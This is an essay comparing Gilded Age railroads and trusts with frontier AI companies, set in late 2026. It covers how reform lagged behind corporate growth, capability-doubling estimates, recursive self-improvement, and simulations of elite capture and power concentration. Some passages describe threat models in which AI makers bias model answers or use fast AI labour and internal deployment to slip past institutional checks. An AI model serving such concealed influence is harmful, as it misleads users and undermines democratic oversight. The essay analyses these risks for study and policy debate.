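# How frontier AI companies differ from Gilded Age corporations in gaining lasting political power, and in how they can be checked

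## How Gilded Age corporations gained political power and how they were checked

The Gilded Age is the period of United States history from about 1870 to 1900, when railroads and industrial combinations grew dominant. It is named after *The Gilded Age: A Tale of Today*, an 1873 novel by Mark Twain and Charles Dudley Warner that satirized the greed and corruption of the time. Most of the laws against the big companies were passed or first had real force during the Progressive Era, which followed from about 1900 to 1917.

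In the Gilded Age, American railroads and trusts gained great power over government, much of it without breaking any law. Reformers then took some of it back, also lawfully, through legislation, regulators, lawsuits, elections and organized public pressure. This process can be called Progressive-style correction. Writers on technology and politics now often compare the railroads and trusts with frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. People who expect Progressive-style correction to work again can be fairly calm about the wealth and lobbying of AI companies today, unlike those who expect entrenchment, meaning that a company turns its present advantage into power that later voters, courts or rivals can hardly undo.

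### How money turned into influence

Until the 1870s, governments supported the railroads with land grants and subsidies and hardly regulated them, according to Gordon's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. A company that chose the route of a line also chose which towns and farms would gain value, so local politicians had good reason to please it. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, railroads competed for long-haul traffic, but short-haul shippers had only one line to use, and farmers, who shipped too little to bargain, paid more than the big customers who received rebates.

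Manufacturers usually combined by forming a trust. Stockholders in several companies handed their shares to a single board of trustees and got certificates for a portion of the joint earnings. Samuel Dodd, a lawyer for Standard Oil, had the idea, and the company put it into effect on January 2, 1882. According to the National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)*, nine trustees then elected the directors and officers of all the component companies. People came to use "trust" for any dominant combination, whatever its legal form. Forming a trust gave firms that might have lobbied against one another a single treasury and a shared set of interests.

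These companies had a lot at stake in the law, and they had several ways to influence the people who made it. Railroads gave free travel passes to legislators, judges and newspaper editors, and they paid retainers to lawyers who held public office or soon would. Much of this was legal. Sage American History's *The Sherman Anti-Trust Act* repeats the joke that John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, could do "anything with the Pennsylvania legislature except refine it".

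Corporations could gain influence in Congress through state legislatures, which chose US senators until 1913. According to the National Archives' *17th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution*, special interests or party machines controlled some legislatures, and reformers dismissed the senators those legislatures chose as puppets and the Senate as a "millionaires' club". A company that won over a majority in one legislature could gain an ally in the Senate, which confirmed federal judges and could block any bill. Presidential campaigns offered a more direct route to influence because no federal law then limited corporate contributions. Marcus Hanna, an Ohio industrialist, raised money from much of the corporate world for William McKinley's campaign against William Jennings Bryan. EBSCO, the reference publisher, treats his effort as a turning point in how Americans pay for elections.

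The courts also helped the companies, though probably more through legal doctrine than through favors. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let states regulate businesses like the railroads. Nine years later, in the *Wabash* case, it struck down an Illinois law against charging more for a short haul than for a long one, ruling that only Congress could regulate commerce between states. Congress had no railroad law at the time. In 1895, in *United States v. E. C. Knight Company*, the Court let the American Sugar Refining Company keep about 98 percent of the country's sugar refining, reasoning that controlling manufacturing was not the same as controlling trade.

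Voters could in principle have thrown out the politicians who allowed all this. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (the US telecommunications regulator) under President Obama, offers an explanation for why they didn't in a 2018 lecture published by Brookings, drawing on Jack Beatty's history of the period, *Age of Betrayal*. On this account, the parties won elections on sectional, racial and religious quarrels, then turned government over to the corporations once in office. The companies therefore did not need to persuade the public, as long as elections were fought over other issues.

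### The reforms of 1887 to 1914

Farmers got the first results. The Granger movement began in the 1860s as a benefit society for isolated rural communities. By the 1870s it was strong enough in the West and South to control several state legislatures, which began regulating the railroads. The National Archives describes the state commissions as "ineffective, incompetent, and even corrupt," and in *Wabash* the Supreme Court then barred them from regulating interstate traffic. Congress passed its own railroad law the following February.

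| Year | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Interstate Commerce Act | Required "just and reasonable" railroad rates, banned rebates and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to oversee the industry |
| 1890 | Sherman Antitrust Act | Outlawed monopolizing and combinations in restraint of interstate trade, and let injured parties sue for triple damages |
| 1904 | *Northern Securities Co. v. United States* | Ended a holding company's control of two competing transcontinental railroads |
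| 1906 | Hepburn Act | Gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power to set maximum railroad rates, and restricted free passes |
| 1907 | Tillman Act | Barred corporations and national banks from giving money to federal campaigns |
| 1911 | *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. United States* | Broke Standard Oil into 34 companies |
| 1913 | Sixteenth Amendment | Allowed a federal income tax without dividing the burden among the states by population |
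| 1913 | Seventeenth Amendment | Gave the election of senators to voters instead of state legislatures |
| 1914 | Clayton Antitrust Act | Added specific offenses to the Sherman Act, among them mergers that substantially lessen competition |
| 1914 | Federal Trade Commission Act | Created a standing agency with power to stop unfair methods of competition |

The correction was slower than it looks from these dates. The Sherman Act passed the Senate 51–1 and the House 242–0, but Congress had left words such as "trust" and "monopoly" undefined, and after *E. C. Knight* the Act seemed to have lost its force. In 1897 the Supreme Court also held that Congress had never given the Interstate Commerce Commission power to set rates, and Congress did not grant that power for another nine years.

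The turning point for antitrust was the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Northern Securities Company v. United States* (1904). The financiers James J. Hill and J. P. Morgan, with their associates, controlled the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific, two parallel railroads from the Great Lakes to the Pacific. They put more than three-quarters of the Great Northern's stock and more than nine-tenths of the Northern Pacific's into a New Jersey holding company. The Court ruled five to four that this was an illegal combination. The main opinion also rejected the argument that the federal government must leave a corporation alone because a state had chartered it, which could have sheltered almost any large company. The justices answered that no state can exempt a corporation in interstate commerce from the rules of Congress.

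In *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the most famous trust. The same ruling narrowed the Sherman Act to "unreasonable or undue" restraints of trade and left judges to decide which restraints those were. Congress responded in 1914 with the Clayton Act, which added new provisions and enforcement schemes, according to Ballotpedia's *Sherman Act*.

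Changing how senators were elected took even longer. The Populist Party called for direct election in 1892, according to the Reagan Library, but the states did not ratify the amendment until 1913. Before the amendment passed, more than half the states had adopted the "Oregon system," in which voters chose a candidate for senator in a primary and candidates for the legislature pledged to honor the result. The Senate's 1912 investigation of bribery in the election of William Lorimer of Illinois discredited the case for letting legislators choose senators.

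The ban on corporate campaign gifts has a similar history. Senator William Chandler introduced a bill around 1900, but it won no support. In the 1904 presidential race, the Democrat, Alton Parker, accused Theodore Roosevelt of taking large sums from corporations in return for influence. Roosevelt denied it, but investigators later confirmed that the gifts had been huge, and he then asked Congress for a law. J. Michael Bitzer, a political scientist who tells the story in an encyclopedia entry for Middle Tennessee State University, notes that Senator Benjamin Tillman, who eventually sponsored the ban, thought Americans had come to see their representatives as agents of corporations.

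The correction lag is the time from when a company's power becomes a problem to when a working remedy binds it. It was 29 years for Standard Oil, counting from the trust of 1882 to the ruling of 1911, and more than thirty for railroad rates, from the first Granger laws to the Hepburn Act.

### How far the reforms worked

On the favorable account, the reforms began weak but eventually bound the companies. The National Archives judges the 1887 law "not very effective" but credits two of its provisions, the annual reports that railroads had to file and the ban on special rates. It also says Roosevelt's administration used the Sherman Act "with considerable success". The breakup of Standard Oil took legal effect. In *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey*, a later round of the same case, a federal court recorded that the old holding company had distributed its stocks as ordered, and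 that two of its former subsidiaries, Standard Oil of New York and Vacuum Oil, had run their businesses independently for almost twenty years.

The campaign finance law did less. Bitzer writes that corporations kept giving members of Congress office space, typewriters and free travel, and kept people on the payroll who worked full time on a campaign. The law's ban is still in force, but Corrado writes in *Money and Politics* that it has lost much of its effect in recent decades.

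Gabriel Kolko, a New Left historian, argued instead in *Railroads and Regulation* and *The Triumph of Conservatism* that railroads were the most important advocates of federal regulation between 1877 and 1916. *A New Gilded Age?* (Rincon Cruz, 2021), a Hoover Institution paper that expresses caution about a new antitrust campaign, restates his case. On this view, railroads could not hold their private cartels together because members could cheat with secret rebates. A federal law that outlawed rebates and steadied rates solved that problem for them, and it moved the fight away from the state legislatures, where populists were strong. The evidence offered is that the share of railroads paying dividends rose from 39 percent in 1888 to 67 percent in 1910, and the dividend rate rose from 2.1 to 5 percent.

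The dividend figures only weakly support Kolko's argument. The 22 years between them included a severe depression and a long recovery, and the Commission had no power over rates for most of that time. The text of the 1887 Act also fits his argument only in part. It banned rebates, as the railroads wanted, but it also banned pooling (the sharing of traffic or earnings among competing lines), which was the cartel itself. Wheeler, citing the historian Doris Kearns Goodwin, recounts that the railroads paid for a large propaganda campaign against a stronger rate bill in 1905. The railroads probably welcomed federal rules that restrained their competitors, fought those that restrained their prices, and got some of each. Even that mixed result seriously qualifies any account in which the people simply defeated the corporations.

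Another difficulty is that Rockefeller's fortune grew after the breakup, as Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* points out. When the holding company distributed its stock, he became a large owner of its pieces, whose share prices rose. Third Bit is a personal blog, and its further claim that several successors "immediately reconsolidated" does not hold for Standard Oil of New York and Vacuum. Krugman (2026) gives some indirect support for the point about the fortune. *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses* uses the first *Forbes* list of top American fortunes, published in 1918, seven years after the ruling, and still describes Rockefeller as the richest man in the world.

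Gilded Age companies were "corrected" only in a modest sense. They stayed large, their owners stayed rich, and business helped write the rules. But a federal agency could now reject the price a railroad wanted to charge, a court could break up a combination against its owners' wishes, and a friendly state legislature could no longer choose a senator. Later governments could build on these changes. A frontier AI company would be correctable in the same sense if courts, regulators and voters could still overrule it on something that mattered to it, years after it became powerful.

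### The frontier AI companies of late 2026

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. Google and Meta develop their models inside much larger businesses that earn most of their revenue from advertising. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a value of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The article calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if one excludes Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, both listed long before. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

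Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion over nine months, about 1,200 percent more than a year earlier, with a staff of roughly 5,300. These figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which also counts more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950. Growth is no longer accelerating, though: Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports a return to an operating loss. Control stays with insiders. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes *The Register* on the arrangement, under which the seven co-founders keep 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the board. (This is a trust in the ordinary legal sense and has nothing to do with the device of 1882.)

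### Who draws the parallel, and what they infer

Wheeler's lecture offers a hopeful version of the argument, though it is about internet providers and platforms and predates ChatGPT by four years. He argues that when a new technology opens a field without rules, the first to arrive make rules that benefit themselves, and the public's representatives eventually step in. He infers that Congress and the regulators should do for digital networks what Roosevelt did for railroads, starting with equal access. His own experience shows that such corrections can be short-lived. In February 2015 his commission voted three to two to adopt an Open Internet Rule, which required internet providers to treat traffic without discrimination. The courts upheld it twice. In December 2017, less than three years after its adoption, a new majority on the commission repealed it, also by three to two, whereas the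 Tillman Act has lasted more than a century despite its gaps.

Ethan Zuckerman, writing in *Prospect* in autumn 2026, compares AI directly with the railroads and is gloomier. He starts from an estimate by the Columbia University economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that US spending on data centers will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 percent of GDP a year, against 2.24 percent a year for the railroads between 1870 and 1890. The railroad figure is money companies actually spent, while most of the AI figure is a projection. Some observers think the projection is inflated, even though it assumes that only about 55 percent of the projects get finished. Zuckerman also cites Anthropic's loss of some $80 billion in the first half of 2026 as a sign that sales are not paying for the expansion, but according to *The Register*, $72.4 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment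 tied to the company's rising valuation.

Zuckerman's political argument does not depend on these numbers. Training a frontier model costs so much that only the best-financed companies can try. As people come to rely on AI for information, its makers can bias answers toward political and business partners in ways that users will not notice. Railroad barons could make land worthless by routing the track elsewhere, but everyone could see where the track went. Zuckerman expects the resulting alliance of industrial and political power, if it forms, to take decades to undo, about as long as the first correction took.

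The economist Paul Krugman thinks the present is worse than the Gilded Age, though his essay is about the very rich in general, with little on AI companies. The 15 richest Americans of 2025 hold a larger share of national wealth than the 5 richest did in 1918 (he uses 15 because the population has more than tripled), and by a *New York Times* count, 300 billionaires supplied 19 percent of political contributions in the 2024 election. He infers that the checks that once limited the harm the very rich could do are mostly gone. The backlash has been much weaker than he would have expected, which he blames on cynicism and fatalism. His view of the backlash may already be out of date, because he wrote before the November 2026 midterms, in which, The Korea Times reports, AI arguably helped bring about a Democratic wave skeptical of data centers.

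Rincon Cruz accepts the parallel but draws the opposite lesson. In his view, popular anger at Standard Oil produced both a celebrated lawsuit and regulation that protected established firms, and anger at technology companies could do the same. He allows that today's software firms may differ because network effects (a service gains value as more people use it) make their dominance self-reinforcing, so antitrust might do more good than harm this time.

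### What correction needed

In the history above, eight conditions held, at least roughly, when the reforms succeeded. A company strong enough to break any one of them might escape reform even if all the others held.

1. Reformers had time. In the 29 years between its trust and its breakup, Standard Oil never grew beyond the reach of a federal lawsuit.
2. One government had authority over the whole business. After *Wabash* that was clearly Congress, and after *Northern Securities* a company could not hide behind its state charter.
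3. The public could find out what the companies were doing. The 1887 Act made railroads print their rates in large type and keep copies in every depot. Henry Lloyd attacked Standard Oil in *The Atlantic* in 1881, and Ida Tarbell's history of the company turned readers against it. Rincon Cruz thinks they misjudged its pricing, but he credits such accounts with the political push behind the 1911 ruling.
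4. Enough legislators could resist the companies, or feared voters more. The Tillman Act and the Seventeenth Amendment each made resistance somewhat easier.
5. The state could do without the company's cooperation. The order in *Northern Securities* stopped the holding company from voting its railroad stock or collecting dividends on it, and nobody had to stop a train.
6. People outside government had something to withhold, whether votes, custom or labor. Premilla Nadasen, a historian interviewed for The New Republic's *Lessons From the Gilded Age* (2018), credits mass organizing and street protest for the reforms she studies, though these are mostly those of the 1930s.
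7. Prosecutors had law they could use. The Sherman Act was vague and for years nearly idle, but it was on the books when Roosevelt wanted it, and he did not have to ask Congress for a new one.
8. The company had weak points that a court order could reach. A railroad could not move its track abroad, and Standard Oil's power over its subsidiaries lay in blocks of stock that a judge could order it to give away.

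## Speed of growth against speed of lawmaking

The slow correction of Standard Oil worked because the company remained subject to the courts. A frontier AI company may grow much faster than Standard Oil did, so an equally slow remedy could arrive after the company has become able to block it.

### The race as a formula

Let L be the correction lag and d the time in which a company's power doubles. If d stays constant, that power grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during the lag. With a four-year lag and a two-year doubling time, the company is four times as powerful when the remedy arrives. If its power doubles every year, it is sixteen times as powerful. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, which is why people who worry about AI companies pay so much attention to pace.

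By the usual estimates, Standard Oil refined about a tenth of the country's oil when Rockefeller incorporated it in 1870 and about nine-tenths by the end of that decade. Its share doubled every 38 months on average, a pace that could not continue because no share can exceed 100 percent. Between the formation of the trust in 1882 and its breakup in 1911, the share fell to roughly two-thirds as new oil fields gave rivals a start.

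Anthropic's revenue has doubled far faster. AI companies usually report a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and Reuters, citing an unnamed source, put it above $65 billion at the end of July 2026. It therefore doubled about six times in 19 months, or about once every 3.2 months. If the company's power had grown at the same rate and continued to do so, then by the time Congress passed a law that took two years, the company would be about 180 times as powerful as when it prompted the law.

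### Where the formula fails

The same arithmetic would put Anthropic's run rate near $12 trillion in the summer of 2028, more than a third of the present US economy. Growth that fast has to stop, and Anthropic's has already slowed. The company told the US securities regulator that its run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The increase since July implies a doubling time of about nine and a half months, three times as long as before.

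These estimates are rough. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports 45 percent growth for the third quarter, equivalent to doubling every five and a half months. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports a surge within a single month and, in the same filing, a warning that growth may slow sharply. Unofficial figures can also be far off. PYMNTS puts OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in late September.

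A better formula limits how large a company can get. If K is the largest size it can reach and P0 is its starting size, then its size after time t is K / (1 + (K/P0 − 1) × 2^(−t/d)). Early on, the company roughly doubles in size every period d, but it can never grow by more than a factor of K/P0. Standard Oil's share of refining could grow at most tenfold, however long the courts took.

Revenue is also a poor measure of power. Walmart takes in several times as much as Anthropic but can't dictate to Congress. Much of Anthropic's future income is already committed. EconoTimes reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about eleven years of revenue at the October rate. But a company can also have far more influence than others with similar sales if officials depend on its product or believe that the country's future depends on it.

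Entrenchment depends on whether the company reaches P*, the level of power at which it can block reform. The company gets there after d × log2(P*/P0), and reformers are in time only if L is shorter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI company would need ten times its present influence. It would get there in 11 months with a doubling time of 3.2 months, in a little over two and a half years with a doubling time of 9.5 months, and in ten and a half years at Standard Oil's pace. Nobody knows what P* is for any real company. It may lie above the ceiling K, in which case even a slow correction arrives in time.

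### How fast the models improve

The abilities of a company's AI models may predict its future power better than its current sales do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Time horizons rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

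The top of that range is uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that in January she forecast the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. It then rose from about five hours to about 12 in two and a half months. She does not take the new number literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the human times for them are often guesses. The 95 percent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase could have been almost nothing or more than tenfold. In May METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached at least 16 hours, and it called measurements above 16 unreliable. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research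 and are also getting harder to measure.

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress on the index has been steady. But a doubling of the score does not mean that capability has doubled, so the index gives no doubling time to put into the formula.

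METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and published their findings on November 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research, but called that number very uncertain. They gave little weight to informal polls in which employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

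The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this is already the start of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. By naive extrapolation, he sees full RSI less than a year away. He also explains why Epoch's curve looks so steady. Anyone who plots only public models can argue that little has changed since 2025 apart from one jump, but the acceleration appears when unreleased models are included. If he is right, lawmakers have been watching a curve that understates the pace of progress because it leaves those models out.

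In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes what these curves measure. He argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade, whereas real research is messy. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI handles much shorter tasks than METR's chart implies. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent success also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because, he says, the company has not released the same detail.

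The evidence for acceleration comes mostly from one company and the evidence against it mostly from two others, and they measure different things. METR acknowledges that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. A real speedup of about two times on well-defined tasks still seems likely. It is harder to establish whether gains in research speed now produce further gains. A single doubling of pace shortens d once, while a feedback loop would keep shortening it, and one year of data is hardly enough to distinguish the two. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its staff had changed their minds about this several times and had no confidence in that view.

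### How long lawmakers take

Lags in lawmaking are easier to date than the growth of companies. For four of these lags, the table calculates 2^(L/d), where L is the lag and d is the doubling time of either Anthropic's revenue since July or Standard Oil's market share in the 1870s.

| From | To | Years | Growth if power doubles every 9.5 months | Growth if power doubles every 38 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
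| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | EU AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | 1.7 | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | EU can enforce its rules on general-purpose models, August 2026 | 3.7 | 25 times | 2 times |
| First bill against corporate campaign gifts, about 1900 | Tillman Act, 1907 | 7 | 460 times | 5 times |
| Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | Hepburn Act gives its commission power over rates, 1906 | 19 | 17 million times | 64 times |

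The 17 million figure is not a realistic forecast, but it shows that a 19-year lag in regulation could outlast an AI company's entire growth phase. By 1887, in contrast, the railroads had already laid well over half the track the country would ever have, so 19 years of weak regulation cost the public a lot of money without letting the railroads grow beyond the reach of regulators.

The European figures look much better, but they make lawmakers seem faster than they were. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so when ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers could add to an existing bill. The power to enforce a rule can also take years to become an effective remedy. The Sherman Act took 14 years to produce the *Northern Securities* ruling, and no one knows how long the first serious case against an AI company will take. On the other hand, few people in November 2022 would have called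 the power of AI companies a problem, and counting from a later date would make the lag shorter.

Reformers could try to start rolling out regulation sooner or to finish faster. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, compares these options with a small model. Technology spreads along an S-shaped curve, S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.386(t − 1))), where t is in years and 1.386 comes from a six-month doubling of training compute. Institutional coverage, I(t), follows a similar curve, with its midpoint at the delay before rollout plus half the length of the rollout. Kim takes a delay of 1.67 years and a rollout of two years from the AI Act's original timetable. The "social burden" is the area between the curves wherever technology is ahead. In the model, starting a year earlier reduces this burden by 64.2 percent, and finishing the rollout in one year instead of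 two reduces it by 30.3 percent.

This result comes almost entirely from how the midpoint is defined. Technology reaches its midpoint after one year and institutions reach theirs after 2.67, so the gap is 1.67 years. An earlier start cuts the gap by a year, or 60 percent, and a shorter rollout cuts it by half a year, or 30 percent. Kim says the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. The model can estimate the effect of delay but cannot show entrenchment, because both curves level off at 1 and institutions always catch up.

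Kim concludes from this that governments should adopt preliminary rules or guidelines early rather than wait for a perfect law. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose it to regulatory capture, where rules come to reflect the industry's wishes. Capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of frontier AI. The railroads helped shape the 1887 Act, which gives the warning some historical support. A quick law that creates an agency and leaves the details open might avoid the worst of the capture, but the Interstate Commerce Commission began that way too, and the courts read its powers narrowly.

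### A simulation of delay and capture

*AI Power Concentration*, an interactive simulation on the web, lets companies weaken the laws that are meant to bind them. Its author describes public awareness, policy and elite capture (the hold of powerful interests over government) as three linked differential equations, but prints only the formula that joins their results:

net reaction = policy strength × (1 − elite capture)

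The user can change the settings. These are the starting values for the main ones.

| Setting | Starting value | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Time for AI capability to double | 7 months | METR's estimate of March 2025 |
| Strength of the feedback from AI to AI research | 0.55 | AI already does an estimated 15 to 35 percent of AI research |
| Delay before the public sees job losses as systemic | 1.5 years | About 1 to 3 years in the past |
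| Delay from awareness to legislation | 2.5 years | Sherman Act 6 years, the EU's data protection law 4, US average 3 to 5 |
| How far enacted laws constrain behavior | 0.50 | EU AI Act about 0.4, strong US antitrust about 0.7 |
| Growth of lobbying | 3 times | OpenAI's lobbying grew sevenfold in one year |
| Share of policy that lobbying can cancel | up to 0.60 | 40 to 80 percent in telecoms and finance |

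The leading AI companies begin with 8 percent of "effective economic power." The crisis comes when they pass 60 percent, which the author calls stable autocracy. They pass it in 2030 or 2031 if jobs are lost quickly, between 2033 and 2036 in a scenario the author draws from public statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and between 2039 and 2042 if firms adopt AI gradually. In the base case, the chance to prevent the crisis ends in 2027.

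In the author's own test, which shifts each setting up and down by half, the date of the crisis depends most on the strength of research feedback and the speed of capability growth, and less on the delays in awareness and legislation. Those delays total four years, in which capability with a seven-month doubling time grows about 116-fold. At the four and a half months that METR's later figures suggest, it grows about 1,600-fold. The delay for legislation is, if anything, optimistic, since it is shorter than every historical example listed beside it. The six years listed for the Sherman Act run only to its passage, well before there was a working remedy.

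The limits on policy probably matter more. If laws can be at most half effective and lobbying cancels 60 percent of their effect, the net reaction cannot exceed 20 percent of full strength (0.5 × 0.4), however early the public reacts. The base case therefore assumes that even a determined government cannot do better than that.

The weakest assumption is that more capable models turn smoothly into a larger share of the economy. Naam's data on real work and the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue are both evidence against it. The author also chose the 60 percent threshold and assumed, rather than found, that no way out exists beyond it. Labor's loss of power becomes irreversible below 5 percent in one part of the simulation and below 10 percent in another. The simulation's timeline has AI automating 60 to 70 percent of mid-level white-collar work in 2026 and 2027, which will soon be easy to check.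 The simulation helps show how capture can cancel reforms that look successful on paper, but its dates deserve little trust.

### Checks that evolved at human speed

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, made a similar case without equations in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She was discussing extreme concentration of power, including seizures of power by force, but her argument about speed also applies to lawful influence. The laws, government institutions and social norms that now keep ambitious people in check evolved over centuries among humans who worked at human speed. AI companies may soon add enormous amounts of fast labor to that system. Hadshar sees no reason to assume that the checks will carry over, and she fears that people with large AI workforces could get around them. Change might come too suddenly for institutions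 to respond, or people might not understand what was happening until it was too late.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* suggests that with very fast progress, elections could come too seldom to have much influence. During a two-year US House term, capability that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold, and capability that doubles every four and a half months grows about fortyfold. Voters would be judging a record from when the technology was much weaker.

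Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, replied that the world may not move this fast. Permits and procurement take time, people resist tools they do not understand, and AI systems that need more computing for each task will spread more slowly. Hadshar agrees that some routes to concentrated power need a very rapid takeoff, but says others do not, and that the slow loss of public understanding may matter more when change is gradual. If things continued at business-as-usual speed, she would expect human institutions to respond in time, but she doesn't find that speed plausible.

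The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly AI capability turns into power outside the laboratory, and those who doubt it will happen quickly have a good case. Firms and agencies adopt new tools slowly, and a company is not yet indispensable while its customers are still working out how to use its product. But this delay helps reformers less than it seems to, because regulators are also slow to adopt new tools. Hadshar's worry that armies could adopt AI slowly for a long time and then suddenly very fast seems to apply to regulators as well.

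Fast change can also speed up reform. The ban on corporate campaign gifts, stalled since about 1900, became law within three years of the accusations against Roosevelt. In 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion rescue of the financial system 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. A sudden and visible harm from AI might shorten the lag in the same way. But the 2008 law mostly sent money to banks, and the main overhaul of financial regulation took almost two more years. Legislatures that act quickly out of fear often give an industry what its companies say they need to survive.

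A shock also has to be visible to prompt legislation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will first operate inside the companies that develop them, possibly for as long as they are in use. Rules tend to develop gradually and in reaction to events, so power that builds up inside a company without a public event may not prompt lawmakers to act at all. METR could detect the acceleration at Anthropic because the company gave METR's staff access, and Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence the public would see.

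## Companies that operate across borders

Acting quickly helps a legislature only if it has authority over the company. After *Wabash*, no state could set the price of a railroad trip that went beyond its borders. The trusts instead escaped state control by choosing which state's law would govern them.

### How companies shopped for charters

An American corporation is chartered by one state, and that state's law determines what it may own. For most of the nineteenth century, states generally did not let one corporation hold stock in another without special permission, which is why Dodd had trustees hold the shares. In 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust. By then New Jersey had begun rewriting its corporation law so that its companies could own stock in companies chartered anywhere. In 1899 Standard Oil put its businesses under a New Jersey holding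 company. The same people stayed in charge, and Ohio could do little about it. New Jersey collected fees and taxes from corporations that did most of their business elsewhere.

New Jersey tightened its incorporation law in 1913, under Governor Woodrow Wilson, and companies turned to Delaware for charters because it had copied the earlier, lenient version in 1899. Delaware still charters most large American companies. Congress never stopped charter shopping and never passed the federal incorporation law that Roosevelt and his successor, William Howard Taft, wanted. But the Sherman Act made the charter matter less, as *Northern Securities* confirmed.

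A single state could also set conditions for out-of-state corporations, because it could refuse them permission to do business there. Texas expelled Waters-Pierce, an oil seller tied to Standard Oil, and the US Supreme Court upheld the expulsion in 1900. The company reorganized, denied that Standard Oil controlled it and got a new permit. When the connection came to light, Texas sued and expelled it again, and in 1909 collected about $1.8 million. Texas could fine and expel a Standard Oil affiliate, but it took a federal court to break up Standard Oil itself.

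Most countries today are in the position Texas was in. An AI company can train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell it in a hundred others, and there is no world legislature to do what Congress did. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a United Nations study which found that seven rich countries had joined all the main international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred countries had joined none.

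### How a global company can resist

A company can do in one country what another country's law forbids. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its pictures. Stability AI is a London company, but Getty dropped the main claim about training during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Location also decided who supervised American technology companies in Europe. Meta and Google put their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish regulator took the lead on their cases under the EU's 2018 data protection law. In 2023 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. The other national regulators overruled it through a joint EU body, which led to a €1.2 billion fine. No worldwide body can overrule a lenient national regulator in this way.

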